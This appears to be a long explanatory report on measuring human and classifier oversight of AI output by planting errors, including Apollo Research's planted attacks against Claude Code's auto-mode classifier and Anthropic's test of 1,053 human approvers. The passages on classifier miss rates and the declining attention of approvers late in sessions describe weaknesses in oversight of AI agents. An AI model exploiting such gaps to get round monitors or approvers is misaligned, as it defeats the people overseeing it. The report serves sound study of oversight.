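Tests of AI reviewers also need newly planted errors. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, planted attacks in records of real coding sessions to test the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic says Apollo shared some of the successful attacks to help it improve the classifier, then retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

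#### Removal

A planted error is easy to remove if it exists only on one person's screen, but people copy and forward documents. The firm therefore needs a register of every planted error's location and correct text, and software that blocks anyone from sending the document until someone has restored that text. Somebody then has to review the restored document, because a reviewer who found the planted error may have stopped reading there. Similarly, airport screeners who catch a planted weapon must inspect the same image again without it.

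Reviewers will also report natural errors that they think were planted. Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. In an office, if a reviewer reports an error and is told it wasn't planted, someone should therefore check the output properly.

#### Feedback

The airport software tells screeners immediately whether they have caught a plant, which is good for training and motivation. A firm that wants to measure ordinary behaviour should wait until the experiment ends to give this feedback, because someone who has just learned of a missed error will probably read the next few outputs more carefully.

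### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on people who approve a coding agent's actions. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request never ran anything dangerous.

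The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 11.6% to 15.8%, so the low rate is very unlikely to be due to chance. The testers should have refused every one of these commands, unlike most of the requests behind the 97% approval rate.

#### People and the classifier compared

Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, and allowed six that the tester had refused. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

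| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As the table shows, testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed. If testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, not six. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers as inattentive as these would therefore add very little as a second check.

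A classifier could reach a high catch rate by blocking nearly everything, but auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test on its own employees.

#### Correcting for random refusals

Some testers may have refused the dangerous command without noticing the danger, for instance because they wanted the agent to do something else. Let R be the observed refusal rate for dangerous commands, k the share of testers who recognised the danger, and f the rate at which everyone else refuses requests anyway. Then:

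R = k + (1 − k) × f

k = (R − f) / (1 − f)

If f is 3%, the rate for ordinary Claude Code users, then (13.6% − 3%) / 97%, or about 11%, of testers recognised the danger. Only the 11% measures checking, although all 143 refusals would have prevented harm.

But the 3% comes from Claude Code users working on their own projects, who had reasons to reject harmless commands, while the testers had little reason to care how the agent did its work. If the testers never refused ordinary requests, the figure stays at 13.6%. If they refused 5% of them, it falls to about 9%. The testers' refusals of ordinary requests in the same sessions would give the right value of f, but Anthropic doesn't report them.

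#### The decline during long sessions

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The 3% correction lowers these figures to about 14% and 2%. By that estimate, hardly anyone was reading the requests late in a session.

Anthropic doesn't say how many testers received the dangerous command late. Even if only 100 did, the confidence interval around 5% would run from about 2% to 11%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 17%.

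Tiredness and habit could explain the drop, but the late group may also have contained different people. Testers who approve everything quickly will reach 50 requests sooner than those who read each one. Suppose 60% of testers refuse a quarter of dangerous commands throughout, and the other 40% refuse 5%. Early in the sessions, the average refusal rate is 17%. If only the careless testers reach 50 requests, the late average is 5%, even though no tester has become less careful.

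To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter could have all testers answer 60 requests and randomly assign each tester to see the dangerous command at number 5 or number 55. The two groups would contain similar people, so any large difference in refusal rates would come from the command's position.

#### How much weight the result can bear

The test environment probably made people less careful. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Both should have made refusal more likely than it would be for a subtle mistake at the end of a working day. Nobody has measured these opposing effects, so the 13.6% applies to this setting and shouldn't be used in the escape formula for another without adjustment.

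Each tester also saw only one plant, which keeps the observations independent but can't show how carefulness varies between people. One tester in seven might catch every dangerous command while the rest catch none, or every tester might catch about one in seven. In the first case, a company could have its careful staff handle approvals, but this wouldn't help in the second.

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and a low human catch rate supports that decision. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they favoured the classifier, which Anthropic designed to block destructive and irreversible actions. An independent repeat of the experiment with published commands would settle this. Still, even if people in ordinary work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the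 testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half of auto mode's 89%.

#### Coverage and detection

Planting errors measures the catch rate but doesn't separate coverage (how much people read) from detection (how often readers spot the error). There would be 143 refusals whether 13.6% of the testers read the request and all of them recognised the danger, or everyone read it and 13.6% recognised the danger. Better warnings might help in the second case, but few people would read them in the first.

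Logs can separate coverage, the share of outputs that staff check, from the detection rate, the share of errors they catch in the outputs they check. Suppose the invented firm plants 100 errors, one per output, and staff catch 24. If the log and a short interview show that staff checked 40 of those outputs, coverage is 40% and the detection rate is 24/40, or 60%. These are the firm's true figures, and it got them without relying on staff to describe their general habits.

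### Estimating all the errors from the ones people found

Mills used planted errors to estimate how many natural errors testers had missed. His method compares the planted errors that people catch with the natural errors they find in the same work:

natural errors in total = natural errors found × plants inserted / plants caught

In the invented firm, staff find 120 natural errors in a month and catch 24 of the 100 planted errors. The estimated total is 120 × 100 / 24, or 500 natural errors, so about 380 escaped. The firm can make this estimate without rechecking all 10,000 outputs.

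The estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to catch as natural ones. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, illustrates the risk with a lake of chub and trout. Biologists release 1,000 marked chub, and fishermen later catch 50 marked and 300 unmarked chub. If marked and unmarked chub are equally easy to catch, the lake has about 6,000 unmarked chub. But the marked chub can't be used to estimate the number of trout unless trout are just as easy to catch. Similarly, natural errors may be harder or easier to catch than planted ones.

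If staff catch planted errors twice as often as natural ones, the 120 natural errors the firm found are 12% of the total, so there are 1,000 natural errors and staff missed 880. If they catch planted errors half as often, there are only 250 natural errors and staff missed 130. The same records are consistent with all these totals, so the firm needs separate evidence to tell whether the planted errors resemble natural ones.

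#### Sorting errors by difficulty

Part of the problem is easier to correct. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* also analyses models that sort errors into categories of difficulty, which helps if the plants include too many easy ones. Suppose the firm's natural errors consist of 250 easy errors, of which staff find 100 (40%), and 250 hard ones, of which they find 20 (8%). The firm doesn't know these totals, and it plants 75 easy errors and 25 hard ones:

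| | Plants inserted | Plants caught | Natural errors found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 30 | 100 | 250 |
| Hard | 25 | 2 | 20 | 250 |
| All, without sorting | 100 | 32 | 120 | 375 |

Estimating the two categories separately gives the correct total of 500, while combining them gives 375. But the estimate for hard errors depends on only two caught plants. With one catch, that estimate would be 500, and with three it would be about 167. A firm that sorts its errors therefore needs many more plants, especially in the hardest category.

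The 1977 report also considers a variant without planted errors. Two people look for errors in the same program independently, and the number of errors both find replaces the number of planted errors caught. This avoids the work of inventing realistic errors, but it underestimates the total if both people find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. If they search in very different ways, they find few errors in common and the estimate is too high.

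### How many plants are enough

If staff catch 24 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 17% to 33%. Mills's formula then gives about 360 to 720 natural errors. The full interval is slightly wider because chance also affects how many natural errors staff find. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct limits for Mills's method.

Small experiments can produce badly wrong estimates. The 1977 report gives the example of a program with 80 original faults and 20 planted ones, in which a tester finds 25 faults. If five of these are plants, the estimate is 80 original faults, which is correct. If four are plants, it is 105, and if six are, it is 63.

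The number of plants needed for a given margin of error is roughly:

n = 4 × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected catch rate and m is the margin. For a catch rate near 24% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the firm needs about 290 plants. A margin of 3 points requires about 810. If the firm can't predict the catch rate, it can use p = 50%, which gives the largest requirement, 400 plants for a margin of 5 points.

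Comparing two catch rates takes more planted errors than estimating one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 24% to 34% after a training course, the firm would need to plant about 320 errors before the course and another 320 after it.

Planting 290 errors in the firm's 10,000 monthly outputs would affect 2.9% of them, the same target share as at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. But plants can change behaviour, because people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. Airports add fictional weapons partly to make threats less rare. The change would be smaller in the invented firm, where 5% of outputs are already wrong, but more plants would still make the workload less natural.

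#### Several plants for one reviewer or document

The calculations so far assume that each planted error is caught or missed independently of the others. But if ten planted errors go to the same reviewer, and that reviewer is careless or has a bad week, most of them may get through together. Ten errors in one report that nobody opens count as only one observation. Statisticians call such groups clusters.

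Let b be the number of plants per reviewer and r the correlation between the results for two plants that the same reviewer sees. The number of independent plants that would carry the same information is:

effective number = n / (1 + (b − 1) × r)

If the firm gives ten planted errors to each of ten reviewers and r is 0.2, the 100 errors give as much information as about 36 independent ones. The interval around 24% widens from 17–33% to about 13–40%. If the firm gives one planted error to each of 100 reviewers, as Anthropic did on a larger scale, the interval does not widen.

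Clustering can also change a study's conclusion. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested versions of an AI code review system on eight cases with planted defects, running each version three times per case. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. Treating the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

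But all three runs had the same result in 21 of the 32 combinations of four versions and eight cases, so Kwon compared the versions case by case. One version did better than another in five cases and tied in the other three. If the two were equally good, the probability that all five differences would favor the same version would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kwon concludes that the study needed 12 to 25 cases, and that more runs on the same eight wouldn't have helped. The reviewers were AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to people who each see several planted errors.

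#### Scoring individual reviewers

A firm that wants to use plants to find out which employees are careless needs a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 plants per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average catch rate was below 90%. The researchers consider that enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 plants per screener, depending on the half-year. The number generally rose as screeners caught more plants, because their scores bunched together near the top.

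Airports can meet these requirements because the average screener saw 345 plants in half a year. If the invented firm has 50 reviewers and uses 290 plants a month, each reviewer sees about six a month and would need 17 months to reach 100. By then, the tools and many of the staff would probably have changed.

Scoring mistakes matter most where the scores have consequences. European rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few planted images, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their results. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough data and drawing the planted images from a large library of representative threats. Most firms would do better to report results for whole departments and leave individual scores out of appraisals.

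### Consent and the Linux kernel experiment

Planting errors deceives people and takes up their time, and it can harm others if a planted error ends up in use. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to see whether they could get through review. The researchers used false identities and didn't ask the developers' permission.

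The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that the experiment consisted of four patches, one of them valid, and that none got past review. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Machek, 2021) quotes a timeline by the kernel's Technical Advisory Board that lists five messages. Either way, the experiment was far too small to measure a catch rate. Even if reviewers recognised all three flawed patches, the true catch rate could be as low as 29%.

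The disruption was much larger than the experiment. In April 2021, the university sent five more patches, which it describes as poor but submitted in good faith for another project. The developers suspected another experiment, and a senior maintainer banned contributions from the university. The advisory board then had to re-review 435 earlier contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. If someone both sides trusted had kept a complete list of the planted patches from the start, the developers could have quickly ruled out the other patches as plants.

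Research on people is usually safeguarded by an institutional review board, a committee that must approve studies before they begin. The researchers and their board had apparently concluded that this study wasn't human experimentation, according to *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021). That conclusion is hard to accept, since the experiment depended on what human reviewers did with the patches. The researchers later apologised for not consulting the community or getting permission, in a letter reproduced in *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*.

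According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the advisory board recommended that the university review patches internally before submitting them, and that the board and researchers write a guide to good practice. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now require anyone experimenting on developers' behaviour to fully disclose the experiment to the individual developers and get their explicit agreement first. Developers have agreed to receive good-faith contributions, but not deliberately flawed ones, which waste their time, damage trust in the contributor's whole organisation and put users at risk.

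Full disclosure conflicts with keeping reviewers unaware of the planted errors. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a field experiment that added artificial popularity ratings and downloads to little-known software projects, argues that asking users for consent beforehand would have made the results unrealistic. It accepts that a review board's approval alone does not justify a study, and defends the experiment by weighing its benefits against narrow, short-lived harms. This defence is weaker for errors planted in working code or medical advice, because one missed error could injure someone outside the experiment.

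In most workplaces, people can consent to an experiment without learning its details. An employer can announce that some AI output over the next six months will contain planted errors, without saying which output or what kind of error. The announcement may make staff more careful at first, so the employer should spread the errors over the six months and compare the first weeks with later ones. Hutchison and colleagues report that students in the Clover study signed a consent form without learning beforehand about the deliberately wrong suggestions, and that the university's review board approved this deception.

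For an open-source project, the experimenter could ask developers to volunteer for a period in which some patches may contain planted errors. A maintainer who doesn't review the patches would hold the register of planted errors and could block any patch on it. In an office, someone independent of the managers should hold the register, so that staff can refuse to take part without their managers finding out. Clients haven't agreed to the experiment, so if a planted error leaves the firm, the experiment should stop at once and the firm should tell whoever received it.

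## Judging whether a planted-error result holds for ordinary work

In experiments that gave people wrong AI output, failure rates range from about 2% to 80%. Much of this range comes from how researchers designed the experiments and what they counted as a failure. Before a firm puts any of these figures into the escape formula, it has to work out how the experiment's errors, participants and conditions differed from its own.

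### Planted errors may be easier or harder than natural ones

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) recorded how students in the same course dealt with planted and natural errors. Their data cover 2,636 sessions by 917 students learning C programming at the University of Auckland. In each session, a student described a program in words, an AI model wrote the code, and the platform ran it against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student saw it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the platform replaced it with a nearly correct version that ran but failed the tests, for example by counting every negative number twice.

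When the first code in a session was faulty, students fixed 89.9% of the injected bugs and 51.2% of the natural ones in their first response. If these were catch rates, injected bugs would be caught about 1.8 times as often as natural ones. But Pădurean and colleagues warn against treating the difference as a causal comparison of difficulty, and several features of the study's design support their warning.

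The platform injected a bug only after the AI had written correct code, so the student had already described the task well enough and the code was one small change away from working. Students who edited the code by hand changed a median of four characters after an injected bug and 24 after a natural one. The AI seldom got the binary addition task right, so that task, which students solved least often, produced many natural bugs and hardly any injected ones. But the gap also appears within each of the other four tasks, so the mix of tasks explains only part of it.

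The definition of a fix also favours injected bugs. Students could edit the code themselves or ask the AI for a new version. A new version counted as a fix if it would have passed the tests before the platform inserted another bug into it. When the bug was injected, the AI had just solved the task, so a student could often get a correct new version without reading the faulty one. Among students who went back to the AI, 87.7% succeeded after an injected bug and 43.3% after a natural one. The gap was smaller among those who edited the code themselves (92.2% against 63.3%).

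Most importantly, students did not have to notice that anything was wrong. The instructions warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and the failed test showed that this program contained one. The study therefore measures how well students repair errors they already know about. To measure noticing, the researchers would have to hide the test results, mix in some correct programs, and ask students to accept or reject each one.

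A firm can reduce this problem by reusing natural errors. It collects AI outputs that a thorough recheck has shown to be wrong and gives them to reviewers who have not seen them. It can also mix these replayed errors with invented ones and compare the catch rates. Suppose staff catch 30 of 100 invented errors and 20 of 100 replayed ones. The ratio of the replayed catch rate to the invented one is 0.67, so a 24% catch rate for invented errors would correspond to about 16% for natural errors. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1.1, so the firm would need several hundred errors of each kind before relying on this correction.

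### Errors are often much more common in the test

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each has a tempting wrong answer. On most trials, participants could consult a built-in ChatGPT assistant. Hidden instructions made it answer correctly on about half of these trials and give the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, on the rest.

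In the first experiment, participants who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, the figure was 73.2%. It is lower partly because the pooled data include people who earned money for correct answers and saw after each question whether they were right. Those participants followed the wrong answer 57.9% of the time.

Both percentages exclude trials where the participant never opened the chat. In the first experiment, participants opened it on 52.8% of the trials where the assistant would have been wrong. They therefore asked for and accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of those trials (0.528 × 0.798).

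An experiment that plants errors in half of an AI's answers has a higher error rate than most workplaces would accept. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. If the same is true of people checking AI output, experiments with frequent errors will overstate the share of errors people catch in ordinary work. The effect could be larger for AI output than for images, because a person in a search experiment has to look at every image, while an AI user who seldom finds a mistake can stop checking.

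But frequent errors can only make people more careful if they notice some of them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants' confidence did not reliably fall as the number of wrong answers they received rose. Many may not have realised how unreliable the assistant was, in which case the high error rate would have done little to make them more careful.

Medical test sets can differ from practice even more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a large Swedish screening trial in which standard reading found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. That study was about the effect of high prevalence, but researchers with other aims also add rare cases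 to have enough of them to measure anything.

The invented firm needs about 290 planted errors to measure its catch rate to within 5 percentage points. Reviewers have to process 580 outputs to see that many if half of all outputs contain one, and 14,500 if 2% do.

A practical compromise is to assign reviewers at random to different error rates and look for a trend. Suppose they catch 40% of errors when 20% of outputs are wrong, 34% at 10%, and 28% at 5%. The catch rate falls by six points each time the error rate halves, which suggests about 22% at an error rate of 2.5%. The projection becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the rates the firm tested, but even a rough trend is better than assuming that the error rate doesn't affect the catch rate.

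### Consequences and feedback can double the rejection rate

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned some participants to earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and to see immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the assistant gave them, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

These participants also rejected fewer correct answers (7.8% against 12.4%), so they had not simply become more suspicious. The gap between the rejection rates for wrong and correct answers grew from about 7.5 percentage points to 34.5. This is good evidence that people can distinguish right from wrong answers much better than they do by default.

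What the 42.3% implies for a workplace is less clear. A lawyer who could lose a client has a far stronger incentive than 20 cents, which is a reason to expect better checking. But the feedback also showed participants that the assistant was often wrong, and Shaw and Nave did not test the feedback separately from the money. A programmer whose code crashes gets similar feedback within seconds, while someone who summarises research papers may never learn that a summary was wrong. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some people only the money and others only the feedback.

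In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw himself says the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't fully map how people use AI. The participants also had no professional knowledge to draw on when solving the puzzles, so experiments with experts are a useful comparison.

### Experience helps, but how much depends on the task

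Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there.

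| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists on mammograms. Some of the fall in accuracy may reflect help from right suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones, because the figures compare the two. The false findings had no visible effect on very experienced readers of brain scans, but each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that such readers are unaffected.

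A workplace should weight such results by how experienced its checkers are. If inexperienced readers handled 70% of a clinic's mammograms and very experienced ones the other 30%, Dratsch and colleagues' figures imply that about 28% of ratings would be correct when the AI's suggestion was wrong. With the shares reversed, about 38% would be. Neither figure is a forecast for a real clinic, because the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a product in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

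Knowing about AI is different from being experienced in the task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned one group to receive error-free advice and the other to receive advice with serious errors in three of the cases. The group given flawed advice scored lower on diagnostic reasoning.

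The course therefore did not fully protect these physicians. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the average effect includes people who never saw the advice. If the flawed advice had lowered the group's average score by ten points and had affected only those who consulted ChatGPT, their average score would have fallen by about 14 points.

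### Why 7% and 80% are not comparable

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower failure rate among pathology experts. The 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI system that made natural errors. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been correct alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong estimate.

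In most of those 560 assessments, the AI could not have overturned a correct judgement, because either the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone. Its cell detection was highly accurate on about half of the images. If its estimate was on the wrong side of the threshold on all the others, at most 280 assessments were at risk, and experts abandoned a right answer in at least 14% of them. If the AI was wrong on only one image in five, and experts working alone had been right on 80% of those, about 90 assessments were at risk and the rate was 42%.

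Let w be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, g the share of those in which the person would have been right alone, and s the share of those people who switch to a wrong answer. Then:

wrongly overturned share of all cases = w × g × s

If w is 10%, g is 90% and s is 80%, the result is 7.2%. The same people could therefore have a failure rate of 7% in one paper and 80% in another.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough data to calculate the rate both ways. In the experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. The errors were again the AI's own rather than planted. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of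 these, which is 35% of the 48 decisions at risk but 2.3% of all decisions.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Following the AI's wrong answer | Trials with a wrong AI in which the participant opened the chat | 79.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | Any wrong rating | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 80.2% |
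| Rosbach and colleagues | Right alone, wrong after wrong AI advice | All AI-assisted assessments | 6.8% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Right alone, wrong after wrong AI advice | All decisions | 2.3% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Right alone, wrong after wrong AI advice | Decisions in which the physician was right and the AI wrong | 35% |

People also change right answers for reasons other than bad advice. Chanda and colleagues counted 23 changes from right to wrong in total, so the other six must have happened when the AI was correct. That is about 1% of the 473 decisions in which physician and AI were both right at first, which is small compared with 35%. In the pathology study, an expert whose estimate was close to 25% could easily have crossed that threshold two weeks later without any AI. A control group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how often this happens.

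The most useful figure for the escape formula is the share of all wrong outputs that people accept. Shaw and Nave's 79.8% comes close to this for outputs that people asked to see. The 35% does not, because it leaves out the questions that the physician and the AI both got wrong, where the physician was probably even more likely to accept the AI's wrong answer.

### Separating failed checks from missing ones

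Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have checked it badly or not at all, and the answer looks the same either way. Shaw and Nave call following a wrong answer "cognitive surrender", meaning that the person adopted it with little scrutiny. But they inferred this from the final answers, so a participant who worked through the assistant's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the answer.

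Some participants would also have given the wrong answer without help, since the assistant's wrong answers were ones that people find tempting. In the first experiment, people without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.5% for people whose assistant was wrong, a difference of 14.3 points. But the people with a wrong assistant opened the chat on only 52.8% of those trials. If the assistant affected only the answers for which they opened it, accuracy on those trials fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). So people gave the assistant's wrong answer on about 80 of every 100 trials in which they consulted it, but would otherwise have answered correctly on only about 27. The 80% rate is relevant to whether people catch AI errors, but it overstates how much harm the AI did.

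Chanda and colleagues' experiment comes closer to isolating failed checks. Before physicians could revise an answer, they had to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When physicians had answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source supported the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did. The numbers are small, and some physicians may have rated sources without reading them properly. Still, requiring everyone to open the sources would not have prevented most of these errors, because the physicians already had to look at them.

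Usage logs can show that someone accepted a long answer too fast to have read it, which rules out a check, or that they opened the source and still accepted the error, which means the check failed. Think-aloud recordings and eye tracking show more of what happened before a person accepted a wrong output. A participant thinking aloud may compare the answer with something they know, or say that they are taking it on trust. Eye tracking distinguishes readers who never looked at the wrong figure, and so did not check it, from those who looked at it and moved on without recognising the error.

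Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the AI's marks were incorrect, which suggests that the marks affected where the readers looked as well as how they judged what they saw. Planted errors should also include omissions, since in this case there was no wrong statement for the reader to challenge.

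Thinking aloud may make people more careful. To test this, an experimenter can log everyone's work, ask a random subsample to think aloud, and see whether the subsample catches more errors than the others.

Staff at the invented firm missed 76 planted errors, 60 of them in outputs they never checked, so giving them more time to review would help more than training them better.

How much people check also depends on whether they answer the question themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues, like Rosbach and colleagues, had people answer first. This shows who would have been right alone, but it also makes people think about a question they might normally have handed straight to the AI. Such experiments therefore probably overestimate how often people who ask the AI first catch its errors. To measure the difference, a researcher can randomly assign half the participants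 to answer first and show the rest the AI's answer immediately.

### Being watched, and knowing about the planted errors

Shaw and Nave's participants, the pathology experts and Chanda and colleagues' physicians had all consented to take part in a study. People may take more care when they know that someone will examine their work. None of the three studies included people who didn't know they were being studied, so the size of this effect is unknown.

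An employer whose software already logs checks can estimate how much announcing planted errors changes checking. Suppose staff open a source or run a test for 25% of outputs in an ordinary month. After the firm announces that it will plant errors, the share rises to 32% for a month and then settles at 26%. If staff caught 24% of the planted errors in that first month, the ordinary catch rate is probably nearer 19% (24% × 25/32), provided they recognise errors equally well whenever they check. Leaving out the first month's results would be simpler than adjusting them. To rule out other causes of the rise, such as a new AI model, the firm can make the announcement to departments at different times, in random order.

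Participants may also work out that someone is planting errors. Pădurean and colleagues told students in a questionnaire that the model made mistakes deliberately, and one replied, "I had my suspicions." Someone who suspects this may start looking for the planted errors, as if the work were a puzzle. To avoid this suspicion, Chanda and colleagues did not mention in their invitations that some of the AI's answers were wrong.

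At the end of an experiment, researchers can ask participants whether they suspected anything and when. They can compare catch rates before and after that point, and before and after each person caught a first planted error. A jump after the first catch suggests that participants were more alert from then on, which makes the earlier results a better guide to ordinary work, although they rest on fewer errors.

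### A checklist for reading a planted-error study

Comparisons within a study usually apply more widely than its overall catch rate. Shaw and Nave's paid and unpaid participants faced the same questions, the same assistant and the same error rate, so the difference between them is less sensitive to those choices than the 80% is. Before using an overall rate, a reader should look for answers to these questions:

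1. Could participants have missed the error? If a warning, a failed test or the wording of the task pointed to it, the study measures repair.
2. Where did the errors come from? Look for examples, and for any comparison with errors that the AI made by itself.
3. What share of the outputs was wrong, and could participants tell? If the share was far above that in ordinary work, treat the catch rate as probably too high.
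4. What is the denominator? Where the data allow, recalculate the result as wrong outputs accepted, divided by all wrong outputs that people received.
5. How often did people reject correct output? Without this, a high catch rate may only reflect general suspicion.
6. How would the same people have done without AI? A control group or an earlier unaided answer is needed to separate the AI's influence from their own mistakes.
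7. What did participants do before accepting an error? If there are no logs, recordings or interviews, the study gives a catch rate but cannot divide it into coverage and detection.
8. Who took part, and what did a mistake cost them? Prefer results from people who do the job in question, and look for separate figures by experience.
9. What did participants know about the study, and did their behaviour change as it went on?
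10. How many different people and errors produced the figure? Thirty ratings by three people are much weaker evidence than one rating each by 30.

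## Auditing a random sample of accepted output

Even when researchers plant errors carefully, people may treat them differently from the AI's own errors. An audit avoids this problem by using ordinary work that people have already accepted. Auditors thoroughly recheck a random sample of these outputs, and the share they find to be wrong estimates the escape rate.

An audit shows how many errors got through, but not whether anyone looked for them. If an AI system gets 4% of its outputs wrong and nobody checks anything, the escape rate is 4%. It is also 4% if the AI gets 20% wrong and staff fix four fifths of the errors.

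### How to run the audit

The firm first lists every output that staff accepted and used in a given period, in the version they used. The auditor can sample only outputs on this list. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, warns that sampling recorded items won't reveal items that nobody recorded. A list taken from the firm's own software will leave out anything staff copied from a private chatbot account.

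A computer draws the sample at random. Financial auditors sometimes pick items haphazardly instead, but Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) point out that this isn't statistical sampling. A manager who picks "a few typical reports" may favour short or tidy ones, and nobody can calculate a valid margin of error for the result.

The auditor needs a written standard that defines an error, grades errors by severity and lists the sources to consult. It should also say how to count outputs that the auditor can't judge to be right or wrong. When auditors test whether a company follows its own controls, the PCAOB says they should ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a failure. A firm auditing AI output can report the escape rate twice, first with the undecided outputs counted as correct and then with them counted as errors. If the auditor finds 12 errors in 300 outputs and can't decide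 on another six, the two rates are 4% and 6%.

The auditor should not know what the first checker decided. If the sample contained only accepted outputs, the auditor would know that the checker had accepted each one, so the firm should mix in some outputs that staff rejected and present all of them in the same format. The auditor's verdicts on the rejected outputs don't count toward the escape rate, but they show how many rejections were justified.

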